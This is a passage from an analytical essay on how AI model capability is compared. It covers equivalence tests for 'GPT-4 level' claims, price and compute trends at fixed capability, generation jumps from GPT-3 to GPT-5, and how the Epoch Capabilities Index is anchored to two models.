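This amounts to two tests at the 5% level, one to rule out that the new model is worse by δ or more and the other to rule out that it is better by δ or more. Drug regulators use the same procedure for generic medicines. They require the 90% interval for the ratio of the generic's absorption to the original's to lie between 80% and 125%.

The margin should depend on how the claim will be used. Someone who wants to know which companies are close behind the leader might disregard a gap worth less than two months of progress, which is 2.3 points at the index's recent rate of 14 points a year. A customer choosing between two models for a narrow task would do better to set a margin in percentage points on that task. Choosing the margin after seeing the scores defeats its purpose, since anyone who sees a gap of 2.7 points can then decide that 3 points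 is unimportant.

The test is easy to apply to published scores when GPT-5 is the reference, because GPT-5 is an anchor and all the uncertainty about a gap lies in the other model's interval. GPT-5.1 scores 149.6, with an interval from 148.6 to 150.8. Relative to GPT-5, that interval is −1.4 to +0.8, which is inside the margin of 2.3, so the index supports calling GPT-5.1 "GPT-5 level". Claude Opus 4.5 has a closer score, 149.97, but it fails the test because its interval relative to GPT-5, −2.0 to +2.7, extends beyond the margin.

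However, many claims that a model is at a certain level mean "at least as good as", and for those only the lower end matters. Claude Opus 4.5 passes this one-sided version, known as a *non-inferiority* test, because its lower end, −2.0, is above −2.3.

Showing that two models are equal on a single benchmark takes many questions. If both have a true success rate of 85% and the margin for counting them as equal is three percentage points, each must answer about 2,400 questions to have an 80% chance of passing the test. With 200 questions, the smallest margin that gives the same chance is about ten points. A margin that wide would let a model with a 76% success rate count as equal to one with 85%, if the measurements were precise enough. Asking both models the same questions reduces the number needed, as it does when testing whether one model has changed.

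### When did an open-weight model reach GPT-4 level?

As shown earlier, the choice of GPT-4 snapshot shifts this date by several months, and the choice of criterion shifts it further. The table applies two criteria to two snapshots, using Epoch AI's September scores.

| Criterion | First open-weight model | Release | Time after the snapshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores at least 126.2 (March 2023 snapshot) | Llama 3.1-405B (129.0) | 23 July 2024 | 16 months |
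| Scores at least 121.9 (June 2023 snapshot) | Llama 3-70B (122.6) | 18 April 2024 | 10 months |
| Interval overlaps the March snapshot's | Mixtral 8x22B (121.2) | 17 April 2024 | 13 months |
| Interval overlaps the June snapshot's | Llama 2-70B (113.6) | 18 July 2023 | 1 month |

The answers span a year. The last can be dismissed because Llama 2-70B scores 8.3 points below the snapshot it supposedly matched. For a question about the original GPT-4, July 2024 is the best of the four dates. Qwen2-72B, an Alibaba model released that June, came within a point of the March snapshot, so a writer who allowed a one-point margin would choose an earlier month.

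The July date is still based on comparing two estimates without testing the difference between them. A test would require the 5th percentile of the differences in the fit-by-fit comparison described earlier to be above −2.3. The two intervals alone aren't enough to calculate that percentile.

They are sufficient when the reference model is an anchor. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is fixed at 130, and the first open-weight model to score higher was Microsoft's Phi-4, with 131.0, dated 12 December 2024 in the table. Phi-4's interval extends to 4.7 points below Claude's score, so it fails the non-inferiority test. DeepSeek-V3, released on 26 December, scores 133.1, and its interval extends to only 1.4 points below Claude's score, so it passes. The stricter test therefore makes the date of the first qualifying model only two weeks later.

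### Two developers' claims

When Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, it described the 405B model as competitive with GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI's index broadly supports that description, placing the model 2.8 points above the March 2023 snapshot of GPT-4, 0.2 above the first GPT-4o and 1.0 below Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Calling it equal to Claude 3.5 Sonnet would go too far, though, because the interval for that difference runs from 5.3 points below Claude to 0.8 above.

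A more recent claim holds up less well. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, released Grok 4.6 in August 2026 and claimed it was as intelligent as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, according to a 9to5Mac headline. Epoch AI scores Grok 4.6 at 156.2, GPT-5.6 Sol at 161.1 and Claude Fable 5 at 162.5. The gaps equal about four and five months of progress at the frontier, and Grok's interval doesn't overlap either of the others. Grok's score equals that of Luna, the lowest-scoring of the three GPT-5.6 models. SpaceXAI may have had in mind particular benchmarks on which Grok does match the other two, but it would then need to name them.

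### The price of a fixed level

Economists and investors use level claims to track how quickly AI is getting cheaper. They take a reference model's benchmark score as a threshold and follow the price of the cheapest model that meets it at each date. The best-known example is "GPT-3.5 level", which in Epoch AI's data means a score of 64.8% on MMLU. GPT-3.5 had that score when it appeared in November 2022, at $20 per million tokens. By October 2024, Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B scored 75% at $0.07 per million tokens. The price had fallen by a factor of 286 in 22 months, or about 22-fold a year.

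A small change in the threshold produces a very different figure. GPT-3.5 Turbo followed in March 2023 with 68.0% on MMLU, and OpenAI charged $2 for it. Starting from that model, the price fell by a factor of 29, or about 8-fold a year, with the same benchmark and the same cheap model at the end. Most of the difference comes from OpenAI's tenfold price cut in the first few months, which the second calculation leaves out.

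The benchmark matters as much as the starting model. GPT-4 cost $37.50 at release. Fourteen months later, in late May 2024, the cheapest model at "GPT-4 level" cost between $0.13 and $2.19, depending on the benchmark.

| Test | GPT-4's score | Cheapest model to match it | Price per million tokens | Fall since March 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 86% | Gemini 1.5 Pro | $2.19 | 17-fold |
| HumanEval | 67% | Claude 3 Haiku | $0.50 | 75-fold |
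| GPQA Diamond | 33% | Gemini 1.5 Flash | $0.13 | 288-fold |
| Chatbot Arena | 1,186 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | $0.13 | 288-fold |

The investment firm a16z treated an MMLU score of 83% as GPT-4 level and found that the price of models at that level had fallen 62-fold by late 2024. At 86%, the cheapest model in Epoch AI's data was still Gemini 1.5 Pro, which makes the fall 17-fold. Some of the gap may come from differences in how the two sources count prices, but many more small models reach 83% than 86%.

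Epoch AI estimates how fast prices fall each year by fitting a trend line through the successive record-low prices for each threshold. Its rates range from 9-fold to 900-fold a year. The price of matching GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond fell 40-fold a year, and the price of matching GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on MMLU was among the slowest to fall. The 900-fold rate is for matching GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond and is based on four models released within seven months. Their prices fell from $7.50 to $0.12, a factor of about 60, which becomes 900 only when the trend is extended to a full year. Epoch AI cautions that the fastest falls are recent and may not last.

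Other estimates are lower. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, cites *The Price of Progress* (2025) for a 5- to 10-fold annual fall in price at a given level of benchmark performance. Zhu also estimated capability from many benchmarks and tracked the lowest price from January 2025 to July 2026. That price fell 37% a year (1.6-fold) among models above the median capability of January 2025, and 57% a year (2.3-fold) among those above the 75th percentile. These figures cover a later period than the 5- to 10-fold estimate, and only seven models were above the 75th percentile at the start. Allowing for error in the capability scores, the 57% could be anything from 20% to 77%.

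A composite score can rank models reliably and still give the wrong price for a fixed capability level, because a level claim depends on the distances between models as well as their order. In one check, Zhu removed six benchmarks that showed signs of having leaked into models' training data. The ranking of models hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.998), but under one treatment of measurement error, the average annual price decline at constant capability shrank from 53% to 30%.

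Most of these figures are prices per token, and a reasoning model may use many more tokens than GPT-4 did to answer the same question. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the price of AI was falling 13-fold a year. That matches an estimate by Emberson and Roodman which, as Zhu describes it, measures the cost of completing tasks. Zhu's own data don't establish that the cost per completed task has fallen, but they can't refute the estimate either, because they cover only 14 of the 87 models that set record-low costs in Emberson and Roodman's data.

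### The compute needed for a fixed level

Researchers use the same idea to measure how much more efficient training has become. If a later model reaches GPT-4 level with a tenth of the compute, better algorithms or data presumably explain the difference. Ho and colleagues tried this directly in an appendix. They divided their capability scale into overlapping bands 0.3 units wide and found the first model in each band whose training compute was known. They then selected later models in the band that used less compute than any before them, and fitted a trend for each band with at least three such models.

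The resulting savings range from 2-fold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about 10-fold. GPT-4 scores 1.60 on this scale. Defining "GPT-4 level" as 1.4 to 1.7 gives savings of 10-fold a year, while defining it as 1.3 to 1.6, with GPT-4 at the upper edge, gives 300-fold. Lowering the band by a tenth of a unit, about two months of progress at the frontier, therefore raises the estimate thirtyfold.

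One reason is that the bands are wide. The frontier rose by 0.55 units a year, so models at the top and bottom of a band can be more than six months of progress apart, and a later model in the same band may need less compute partly because it is less capable. Short intervals also cause problems, as they do with prices. Ho and colleagues point out that GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used around a fifth of the training compute. If that monthly saving continued for a year, compute requirements would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million.

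They consider the band method quite unreliable and prefer to first estimate how capability rises with compute within a family of models trained in the same way, then attribute the remaining gains to better algorithms. This gives a central estimate of a 6-fold saving in compute per year, but the estimates from the three Llama families they used range from no saving to 50-fold.

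## Counting progress in jumps between model generations

People can describe how much more capable one model is than another by counting generation jumps, such as the one from GPT-4 to GPT-5. A label like "above GPT-4 level" doesn't give the size of the gap, because it applies both to GPT-4o, which is slightly more capable than GPT-4, and to far more capable models released two years later.

### The unit and a worked example

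Ho and colleagues suggest this unit because many AI researchers have used both GPT-4 and GPT-5. On their scale the March 2023 version of GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5, at high reasoning effort, scores 2.65, so one GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jump is 1.05 units long. The distance from GPT-4 to any model m, in jumps, is

$$J(m)=\frac{C_m-C_{\text{GPT-4}}}{C_{\text{GPT-5}}-C_{\text{GPT-4}}}$$

For example, o1-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, scores 2.16 at high effort. That is 0.56 units above GPT-4, or about half of a 1.05-unit jump (0.56 ÷ 1.05 = 0.53). GPT-4o scores 1.77, only 0.16 of a jump above GPT-4.

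The formula also works on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where the September 2026 scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5 are 126.2 and 150. A jump is therefore 23.8 points, and Claude Fable 5, at 162.5, is 0.53 jumps above GPT-5. GPT-5's score is fixed as an anchor for the scale, but GPT-4's is an estimate with an interval of 120.8 to 130.1. The jump could therefore be anywhere from 19.9 to 29.2 points, which would put Fable 5 between 0.43 and 0.63 jumps above GPT-5 even if Fable 5's own score were exact.

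Ho and colleagues also use jumps to express a forecast. The best models on their scale improved by about 0.55 units a year, or half the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Extending that rate for three years gives a gain of 1.65 units by October 2028. They describe this gain as three times the jump from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5, or twice the jump from GPT-4o to GPT-5. It is also 1.6 times the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Anyone who forecasts "two more jumps" needs to name the two models that define a jump, or readers may imagine a gain nearly twice as large as the one intended. Their forecast assumes that the trend continues. The same method, applied in September 2024, would have underestimated the following year's progress, probably because reasoning models were about to spread.

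Even people who measure progress in jumps between model generations have doubts about the unit. Intuitions about models are vague, and it is unclear which tasks a system two jumps beyond today's best could do. People's sense of the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5 may also be unreliable, because it may partly reflect speed and price.

As an alternative to jumps, Ho and colleagues convert capability into METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Their fitted line implies that one GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jump multiplies the horizon by e^(3.69 × 1.05), or about 48. METR measured a factor of about 25 in August 2025, so the conversion is off by about a factor of two for the two models that define the jump. The October 2028 forecast becomes a horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. Weeks of work are easier to picture than jumps, but converting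 the forecast to weeks doesn't make it more certain.

### Whether successive jumps are equal

People who expect "another jump like GPT-3 to GPT-4" assume that one generation's advance helps predict the next. The jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was as large as the one before it by some measures but not by others.

| Measure | GPT-3 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability score | 0.61 units | 0.99 units |
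| Time horizon (2025 figures) | 36-fold | 25-fold |
| MMLU score | 42 percentage points | a few points |
| Training compute | 27- to 133-fold | probably under 10-fold |
| Time between releases | 34 months | 29 months |

The capability scores come from an appendix in which Ho and colleagues added about 100 pre-2023 results to their data and refitted their statistical model. By these scores, the second jump was 1.6 times as large as the first. The refit reduced the GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jump from 1.05 units to 0.99. Ho and colleagues warn that scores for the early models are especially unreliable because so few results exist for them.

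The GPT-3 score in the appendix is also a problem because it belongs to text-davinci-001, a version that could follow instructions and came out in 2021, according to *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*, an article in the AI newsletter Obsolete. The original GPT-3 of May 2020 could barely follow instructions. If it would have scored lower, the jump to GPT-4 was larger than 0.61 units. The two jumps would be equal if the original scored 0.63, compared with text-davinci-001's 1.01. That difference is about eleven months of progress at this longer data set's rate of 0.42 units a year, so using the later version may explain part of the inequality but probably not all of it.

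When GPT-5 came out, Epoch AI used METR's measurements to calculate that GPT-4's time horizon was 36 times GPT-3's, and GPT-5's was 25 times GPT-4's. These gains equal 5.2 and 4.6 doublings, so the second was about a tenth smaller on a logarithmic scale. METR has since revised the GPT-4 and GPT-5 horizons, which increases the second gain and may make it the larger of the two.

For jumps of 0.61 and 0.99 units, the conversion formula predicts horizon gains of about 9-fold and 39-fold. The first prediction is only about a quarter of the measured gain, while the second is about one and a half times the measured gain. The two measures therefore differ mostly on GPT-3, the model for which Ho and colleagues had the least data.

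### Comparing benchmark gains across five years

Most of Epoch AI's comparison concerns benchmark scores, but it could not compare the three models' scores directly. By the time GPT-5 appeared, other models had saturated most of the tests on which GPT-3 had scored well enough to be informative. OpenAI's o3 had reached 93% on MMLU, and o4-mini 99% on HumanEval. Epoch AI therefore used different benchmarks for each jump. It looked for tests that people in AI cited widely at the time and that the earlier model had struggled with, because it wanted to capture "perceived progress".

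The comparison shows that both jumps were large, but its design makes it a poor way to tell which was larger. A test that the earlier model failed leaves the later one plenty of room to improve, and researchers tend to cite tests on which models are making progress. Epoch AI describes the approach as naive and the choice of benchmarks as subjective.

Epoch AI also had to use later versions of GPT-4 on three of the tests, because it couldn't obtain evaluations of the original March 2023 release. It used the June 2023 snapshot for GPQA Diamond and MATH Level 5, and GPT-4 Turbo from April 2024 for the mock AIME mathematics problems. It calls GPT-5's measured gains a "loose lower bound", reasoning that the later versions were better than the original and so made the gains look smaller. That is plausible for GPT-4 Turbo but less safe for the June snapshot, which scores 4.3 points below the March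 release on Epoch AI's own index. If the June snapshot was also worse on GPQA Diamond and MATH Level 5, the comparison overstates GPT-5's gains on those tests.

Counting gains in percentage points causes another difficulty, which Epoch AI acknowledges. Going from 90% to 95% is arguably harder than going from 50% to 55%, but both count as five points. The logistic curve behind the capability index gives a way to estimate how much harder. On that curve, the capability needed to move from a success rate p₁ to p₂ is

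$$\Delta C=\frac{1}{\alpha}\left[\ln\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}-\ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1}\right]$$

where α is the benchmark's slope. The bracket is 0.75 for the rise from 90% to 95% and 0.20 for the rise from 50% to 55%, so the first takes 3.7 times as much capability.

In the table's MMLU figures, GPT-3 scored 44% and GPT-4 scored 86%, which makes the bracket 2.06. An equally large gain in capability from 86% would raise the score to 98%. GPT-5 could therefore have advanced as much as GPT-4 did and still have added only 12 points instead of 42. Errors in a benchmark's questions can also keep any model from reaching 98%.

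### Training compute as the measure of a generation

For several years, the number in a GPT model's name roughly indicated how much computation OpenAI had used to train it. *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the opening part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay series *Situational Awareness*, estimates that training GPT-2 took about 4 × 10²¹ arithmetic operations and GPT-3 about 3 × 10²³, or 75 times as much. It estimates that GPT-4 took between 8 × 10²⁴ and 4 × 10²⁵, or 27 to 133 times as much as GPT-3. People usually summarize these jumps as a hundredfold increase per generation. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, a GPT-5 that continued the pattern would have needed about 10²⁷ operations.

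If one generation means a hundredfold increase in training compute, GPT-5 was probably less than half a generation beyond GPT-4. In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), Epoch AI concludes that GPT-5 very likely took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released in February 2025. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *Notes and updates on GPT-5*, puts GPT-4.5 at about ten times GPT-4's compute. If both estimates are right, GPT-5 used less than about ten times as much compute as GPT-4, and a tenfold increase is half a generation on a logarithmic scale.

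Epoch AI attributes this to a change in training methods. Developers *pre-train* a model on huge amounts of text, then *post-train* it to follow instructions and solve problems. They used to use about a hundred times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. From about September 2024, the techniques behind reasoning models made post-training much more productive. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer who had needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training could now get the same performance from $20 million and $2 million. With Anthropic ahead in coding, OpenAI didn't have time to prepare the experiments and training data needed to scale up the new techniques on a model as large as GPT-4.5.

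These figures cover only the final training run. OpenAI's total spending on compute for research and development was probably rising, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Even for a single run, it isn't obvious what to count. If a large model writes training text for a smaller one, the large model's compute could arguably be included in the smaller model's total. Defining a generation by compute therefore requires a rule for what to include, and outsiders rarely have the data to apply one.

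### Elapsed time

A generation could also mean a period of time. Obsolete counts 34 months from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 29 months from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Dividing these periods by the number of doublings in time horizon gives 6.6 months per doubling for the first jump and 6.2 for the second. On the 2025 figures, the second jump was smaller than the first, but its doublings came slightly faster.

The pace may also have changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5. When Ho and colleagues searched their data for an acceleration, the best fit showed frontier progress speeding up from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year in April 2024. A jump the size of GPT-4 to GPT-5 would take three years at the slower rate and a year and a half at the faster one. They treat such a result as a reason to look further, because the same procedure found an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none. Still, "one generation ahead" is a poor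 way to express a lead in months, since the length of a generation depends on when it began.

### The developer's choice of name

OpenAI could have given the name GPT-5 to a different model. Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 was probably an attempt to build a model with that name. Obsolete suggests OpenAI could have used it for o3, the reasoning model it announced in December 2024. The table shows how long the jump from GPT-4 would be in each case, and what the forecast of 1.65 further units would then mean.

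| Model named "GPT-5" | Capability score | Jump from GPT-4 | Forecast gain in jumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 2.09 | 0.49 | 3.4 |
| o3 (high effort) | 2.51 | 0.91 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 2.65 | 1.05 | 1.6 |

The forecast is the same in every row, but the highest number of jumps is more than twice the lowest. The steps between OpenAI's other models vary even more. OpenAI's safety framework gives o1 to o3 as an example of a generational improvement, yet that step is 0.23 units, about a fifth of the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

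GPT-4.5's name fits its position between GPT-4 and GPT-5. It used about ten times GPT-4's compute, which is half a generation on a logarithmic scale where a full generation is a hundredfold increase. Its capability score puts it 0.47 of the way from GPT-4 to GPT-5, but OpenAI couldn't have calculated that figure in February 2025 because GPT-5 didn't exist yet.

The name GPT-5 is also less precise than earlier GPT names. Interconnects' *GPT-5 and the arc of progress* describes GPT-5 in ChatGPT as a system with a fast model for most questions, a reasoning model for harder ones and a router that chooses between them. Two people who used "GPT-5" in its first week may have got most of their answers from different models. The score of 2.65 is for the version that reasons at high effort, so it overstates the jump for anyone whose questions the router usually sent to the fast model.

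### Why many people found GPT-5 disappointing

After GPT-5's release in August 2025, *New Scientist* reported that its "modest gains" suggested a slowdown, *The New Yorker* asked whether AI might not get much better, and the *Financial Times* asked whether AI was hitting a wall. The *New Scientist* writer told Obsolete that he had relied partly on MMLU and HumanEval. GPT-3 solved none of the HumanEval problems, GPT-4 solved 67% and GPT-5 solved 93.4%. As the MMLU calculation showed, gains must shrink as scores near a test's maximum, so smaller gains there are weak evidence of a slowdown.

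There were better reasons to be disappointed with GPT-5. On the time-horizon estimates available then, it improved somewhat less than the previous generation had. OpenAI had abandoned the hundredfold increase in compute that people associated with a new GPT number. Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, thought GPT-5 was a solid step on the existing trend but far from a step change, and that it weakened the case for an exponential take-off in ability. He considered it a good system that OpenAI had oversold. The launch also included mislabelled charts and faulty demonstrations, and OpenAI withdrew its older models from ChatGPT without warning, a decision it soon reversed.

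Obsolete replies that people were comparing GPT-5 with models a few months old, but remembered GPT-4 in comparison with much older technology. On the capability scale of Ho and colleagues, scores rose by 0.17 units from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, 0.51 from GPT-4o to o1, 0.23 from o1 to o3 and 0.14 from o3 to GPT-5. Someone who had been using o3 therefore saw only 13% of the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 when it came out. The step from o3 to GPT-5 was close to the frontier's trend of 0.55 units a year, which would have given a rise of about 0.17 in the less than four months since o3's release.

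Ho and colleagues offer the same explanation for the mismatch between their scores and public feeling. OpenAI did release GPT-3.5 between GPT-3 and GPT-4, but that supports Obsolete's argument. METR's estimates at the time were 36 seconds for GPT-3.5, five minutes for GPT-4 and two hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5. Early ChatGPT users who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 were astonished by an 8-fold gain, and GPT-5 was a 27-fold gain on GPT-4. Obsolete also cites a composite of leading benchmarks on which GPT-4 scores 25 out of 100 and GPT-5 scores 69. At least 136 newer models score higher than GPT-4 on it.

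The argument that intermediate releases hid the advance is convincing for measured capability. The September 2026 index also shows progress continuing after GPT-5, with Claude Fable 5 half a jump above it. But equal gains in score need not be equally useful. Obsolete itself points out that learning to follow instructions turned GPT-3 from a curiosity into a product that anyone could use, and a later gain of the same size need not make as much possible. People who remember the change from GPT-3 to GPT-4 as the bigger one may be right about its effect on their own work.

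The disappointment with GPT-5 had political consequences. Two days after the release, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, wrote that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". *GPT-5 the Reverse DeepSeek Moment* describes officials in Washington quickly concluding that AI would not improve much further, although GPT-5's reasoning versions were the best in their classes and use of OpenAI's models had risen. These officials were judging the whole field by one company's choice of which model to call GPT-5.

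### A forecast of another GPT-2-to-GPT-4 jump

In an influential June 2024 forecast, Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that by the end of 2027 AI would make another advance as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. He thought this could plausibly produce AGI (artificial general intelligence), by which he meant a system able to do all the work of an AI researcher or engineer.

Aschenbrenner counted orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, in *effective compute*, which combines the computation used in training with improvements in how efficiently algorithms use it. From GPT-2 to GPT-4, he estimated 3.5 to 4 orders of magnitude from computation and 1 to 2 from algorithms, for a total of 4.5 to 6. For the four years after GPT-4, he expected 2 to 3 from computation and 1 to 3 from algorithms, for a total of 3 to 6, with a best guess of 5. He also expected gains from *unhobbling*,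 his term for changes such as giving models tools or teaching them to reason for longer. The low end of his forecast, 3, is well below the low end of his estimate for GPT-2 to GPT-4, 4.5, so his range included a smaller advance than his headline forecast.

He compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student. He expected another jump of that size to produce models that outperform experts with PhDs. He called the comparison with children imperfect, and warned that developers might run out of training data and that progress could stall.

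Inputs have grown roughly as Aschenbrenner forecast. *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (June 2026) rates this growth "on track", citing an audit that found individual models fell within about half an order of magnitude of the trend. But training compute for the best models grew more slowly than he expected. According to Epoch AI, most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute, whereas growth of half an order of magnitude a year would have meant about 18 times. The largest training runs did grow faster than that, but they didn't always produce the best models. Better post-training made up much of the difference. Aschenbrenner had expected such gains on top of larger training runs, not in place of them.

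One of Aschenbrenner's more specific predictions, that GPQA would fall within "the next generation or two", did well. Claude 3 Opus scored about 60% when he wrote, and *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* reports 88.4% for GPT-5 and 94.3% for the later Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

Progress toward the big jump could be well ahead of schedule or slightly behind it, depending on the measure. None of these comparisons includes a score for GPT-2. If the gap from GPT-2 to GPT-3 was as large as the gap from GPT-3 to GPT-4, the full jump is 2 × 0.61 = 1.22 units on the capability scale, and GPT-5 had covered 81% of it by August 2025, about halfway through the period. Claude Fable 5, which is 1.5 times as far above GPT-4 as GPT-5 is, would already be past the end of the jump. Under the same assumption, the full jump on the 2025 time horizons is a factor of 36 × 36, or about 1,300, and GPT-5's 25-fold gain covers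 only 45% of it on a logarithmic scale. The assumption about GPT-2 is a guess, and the early scores are unreliable.

The June 2026 scorecard rated the prediction of AGI by 2027 "open", because AI agents were strong at programming but had not yet shown that they could carry out research from start to finish on their own. It also repeated an observation from *How did Leo do?* (2026) that models had reached the predicted benchmark scores without the shock Aschenbrenner described. Claude did most of the analysis for that evaluation. The scorecard's author also relied heavily on Claude and estimated that more than 30% of the scorecard's text was probably AI-generated, so neither is a strong independent check.

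The AGI prediction counts as wrong on the scorecard if no system has automated a meaningful fraction of AI research engineering by 1 January 2028. The scorecard's author has asked readers to help define "meaningful" before the deadline. This criterion is still vague, but it is easier to settle than whether a jump was as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

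## Fixing a capability index to two named models

Two named models set the scale of the Epoch Capabilities Index, just as two set the length of a generation jump. Epoch AI gives the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. It assigns these scores in the last step of a longer calculation, and the earlier steps determine most of what the index measures.

### From benchmark scores to raw scores

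The index combines results from 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. It uses the logistic formula introduced earlier, in which a model's expected score depends on its capability C, the benchmark's difficulty D and the benchmark's slope α. The formula is simplest in terms of log-odds, the natural logarithm of the success rate divided by the failure rate:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\alpha_b\,(C_m-D_b)$$

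A success rate of 50% has log-odds of 0, 73% has log-odds of 1, and 27% has log-odds of −1.

Nobody knows the three quantities on the right in advance, so the computer has to estimate them together. Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 0.1, and one model scores 73% on the first and 27% on the second. The model's capability is then 10 points above the first benchmark's difficulty (1 ÷ 0.1) and 10 points below the second's, so the second benchmark is 20 points harder. If a second model took only the first benchmark, a third model took only the second benchmark, and both scored 50%, the third model is 20 points more capable than the second model, although they have no test in common.

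Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has one of 0.21. As a model's capability goes from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models close to its difficulty, while WeirdML is informative over a wider range, since a model needs about 35 points of capability to get from 20% to 80% on it, compared with 13 on ARC-AGI.

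Expected scores depend only on the product of a slope and a gap, so the whole scale can be shifted or stretched without changing how well it fits the data. Someone has to choose two numbers, one for the origin and one for the unit, before the estimates have definite values.

Real scores also scatter around the curve, so many combinations of capabilities, difficulties and slopes are plausible. Epoch AI uses Bayesian estimation, in which a computer generates thousands of these combinations, called *draws*, and favours those that explain the scores well. A model's published score is its average over the draws, which also supply its 90% interval. The calculation ignores release dates, developers and training compute. It allows for more scatter in middling scores than in extreme ones. If scores on a benchmark typically miss the curve by 10 percentage points near 50%, it expects them to miss by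 6 near 90%. (The September 2026 intervals come from 500 resampled data sets instead of Bayesian draws, but the anchors have the same role in both methods.)

The computation needs a scale, so Epoch AI temporarily requires the difficulties to add up to zero and the slopes to have a geometric mean of 1. This would be a poor scale for publication because zero would be the average difficulty of whichever benchmarks the index included. Adding one benchmark 2 units harder than the average of the existing 41 would lower every model's raw score by about 0.05 (2 ÷ 42). New benchmarks are usually harder than old ones, so these reductions would accumulate.

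### Converting to 130 and 150

A straight-line conversion replaces the temporary scale with one that depends on the two anchor models:

$$\text{ECI}_m=130+20\times\frac{C_m-C_{\text{Sonnet}}}{C_{\text{GPT-5}}-C_{\text{Sonnet}}}$$

The fraction measures how far model m is from Sonnet in the direction of GPT-5. Ho and colleagues give raw scores of 1.81 for Sonnet, 2.65 for GPT-5 and 1.60 for GPT-4. Sonnet and GPT-5 are 0.84 units apart. GPT-4 is 0.21 units below Sonnet, a quarter of that distance in the opposite direction. A quarter of 20 is 5, so GPT-4 gets 125.0.

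One raw unit equals 23.8 points (20 ÷ 0.84). The paper's figure for frontier progress, 0.55 units a year, converts to 13.1 points a year, close to the 14 that Epoch AI reported in September 2026. The same conversion gives 133.8 for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 146.7 for o3, both within half a point of their September scores. GPT-4's September score is 1.2 points higher than its converted score, because scores differ somewhat between editions.

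The choice of raw scale does not affect the result. For example, doubling every raw score and adding 3 gives 6.62 for Sonnet, 8.30 for GPT-5 and 6.20 for GPT-4. GPT-4 is now 0.42 units below Sonnet and the anchors are 1.68 apart, so the fraction is still minus a quarter and GPT-4 still gets 125.0. Changing the anchors does not alter the order of the models or the ratio of any gap to any other.

### How errors in the anchors affect other scores

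Epoch AI states that the two anchor models have "no uncertainty". This is true of their published scores, but only because Epoch recalculates the conversion for every draw. The estimate of GPT-5's raw capability varies from draw to draw like any other model's, and the conversion sets it to 150 each time. Any error in that estimate appears in the non-anchor models' scores instead.

The table shows three invented draws in which only the anchors vary. In each draw, GPT-4 has a raw score of 1.60 and a frontier model has 3.20.

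| Sonnet (raw) | GPT-5 (raw) | GPT-4 on the index | Frontier model on the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.81 | 2.65 | 125.0 | 163.1 |
| 1.91 | 2.65 | 121.6 | 164.9 |
| 1.81 | 2.75 | 125.5 | 159.6 |

Raising Sonnet by 0.1 units moves GPT-4 by 3.4 points and the frontier model by 1.8. Raising GPT-5 by the same amount moves GPT-4 by half a point and the frontier model by 3.5.

Suppose new evidence shows that GPT-5 is 21 points above Sonnet instead of 20. GPT-5's score stays fixed at 150, so 21 old points become 20 new ones. A model at 170, about where Epoch AI's trend line puts the frontier at the end of 2026, was 40 points above Sonnet. It is now 40 × 20 ÷ 21 = 38.1 points above, so its score falls to 168.1. A model at 140 loses only half a point.

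For small errors, a simple rule covers all such cases. If x is a model's score and e stands for the error in a model's estimated position, in points, then

$$\text{error in }x\approx e_x-(1-t)\,e_{\text{Sonnet}}-t\,e_{\text{GPT-5}},\qquad t=\frac{x-130}{20}$$

At 140, t is 0.5, so the score includes half of each anchor's error. At 170, t is 2, so it includes twice GPT-5's error. If the anchors have independent errors, each with a standard deviation of one point, their combined effect on the score has a standard deviation of √((1 − t)² + t²) points. That is 0.7 points at 140, 1.7 at 162.5, 2.2 at 170 and 3.6 at 90. The effect is smallest midway between the anchors and grows with distance from that midpoint.

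Intervals in the September 2026 data also widen away from the anchors, though not evenly.

| Model | ECI score | Width of 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 96.0 | 17.8 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 126.2 | 9.3 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 128.8 | 6.5 |
| o1 | 142.7 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.1 | 149.6 | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 156.5 | 3.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 6.4 |

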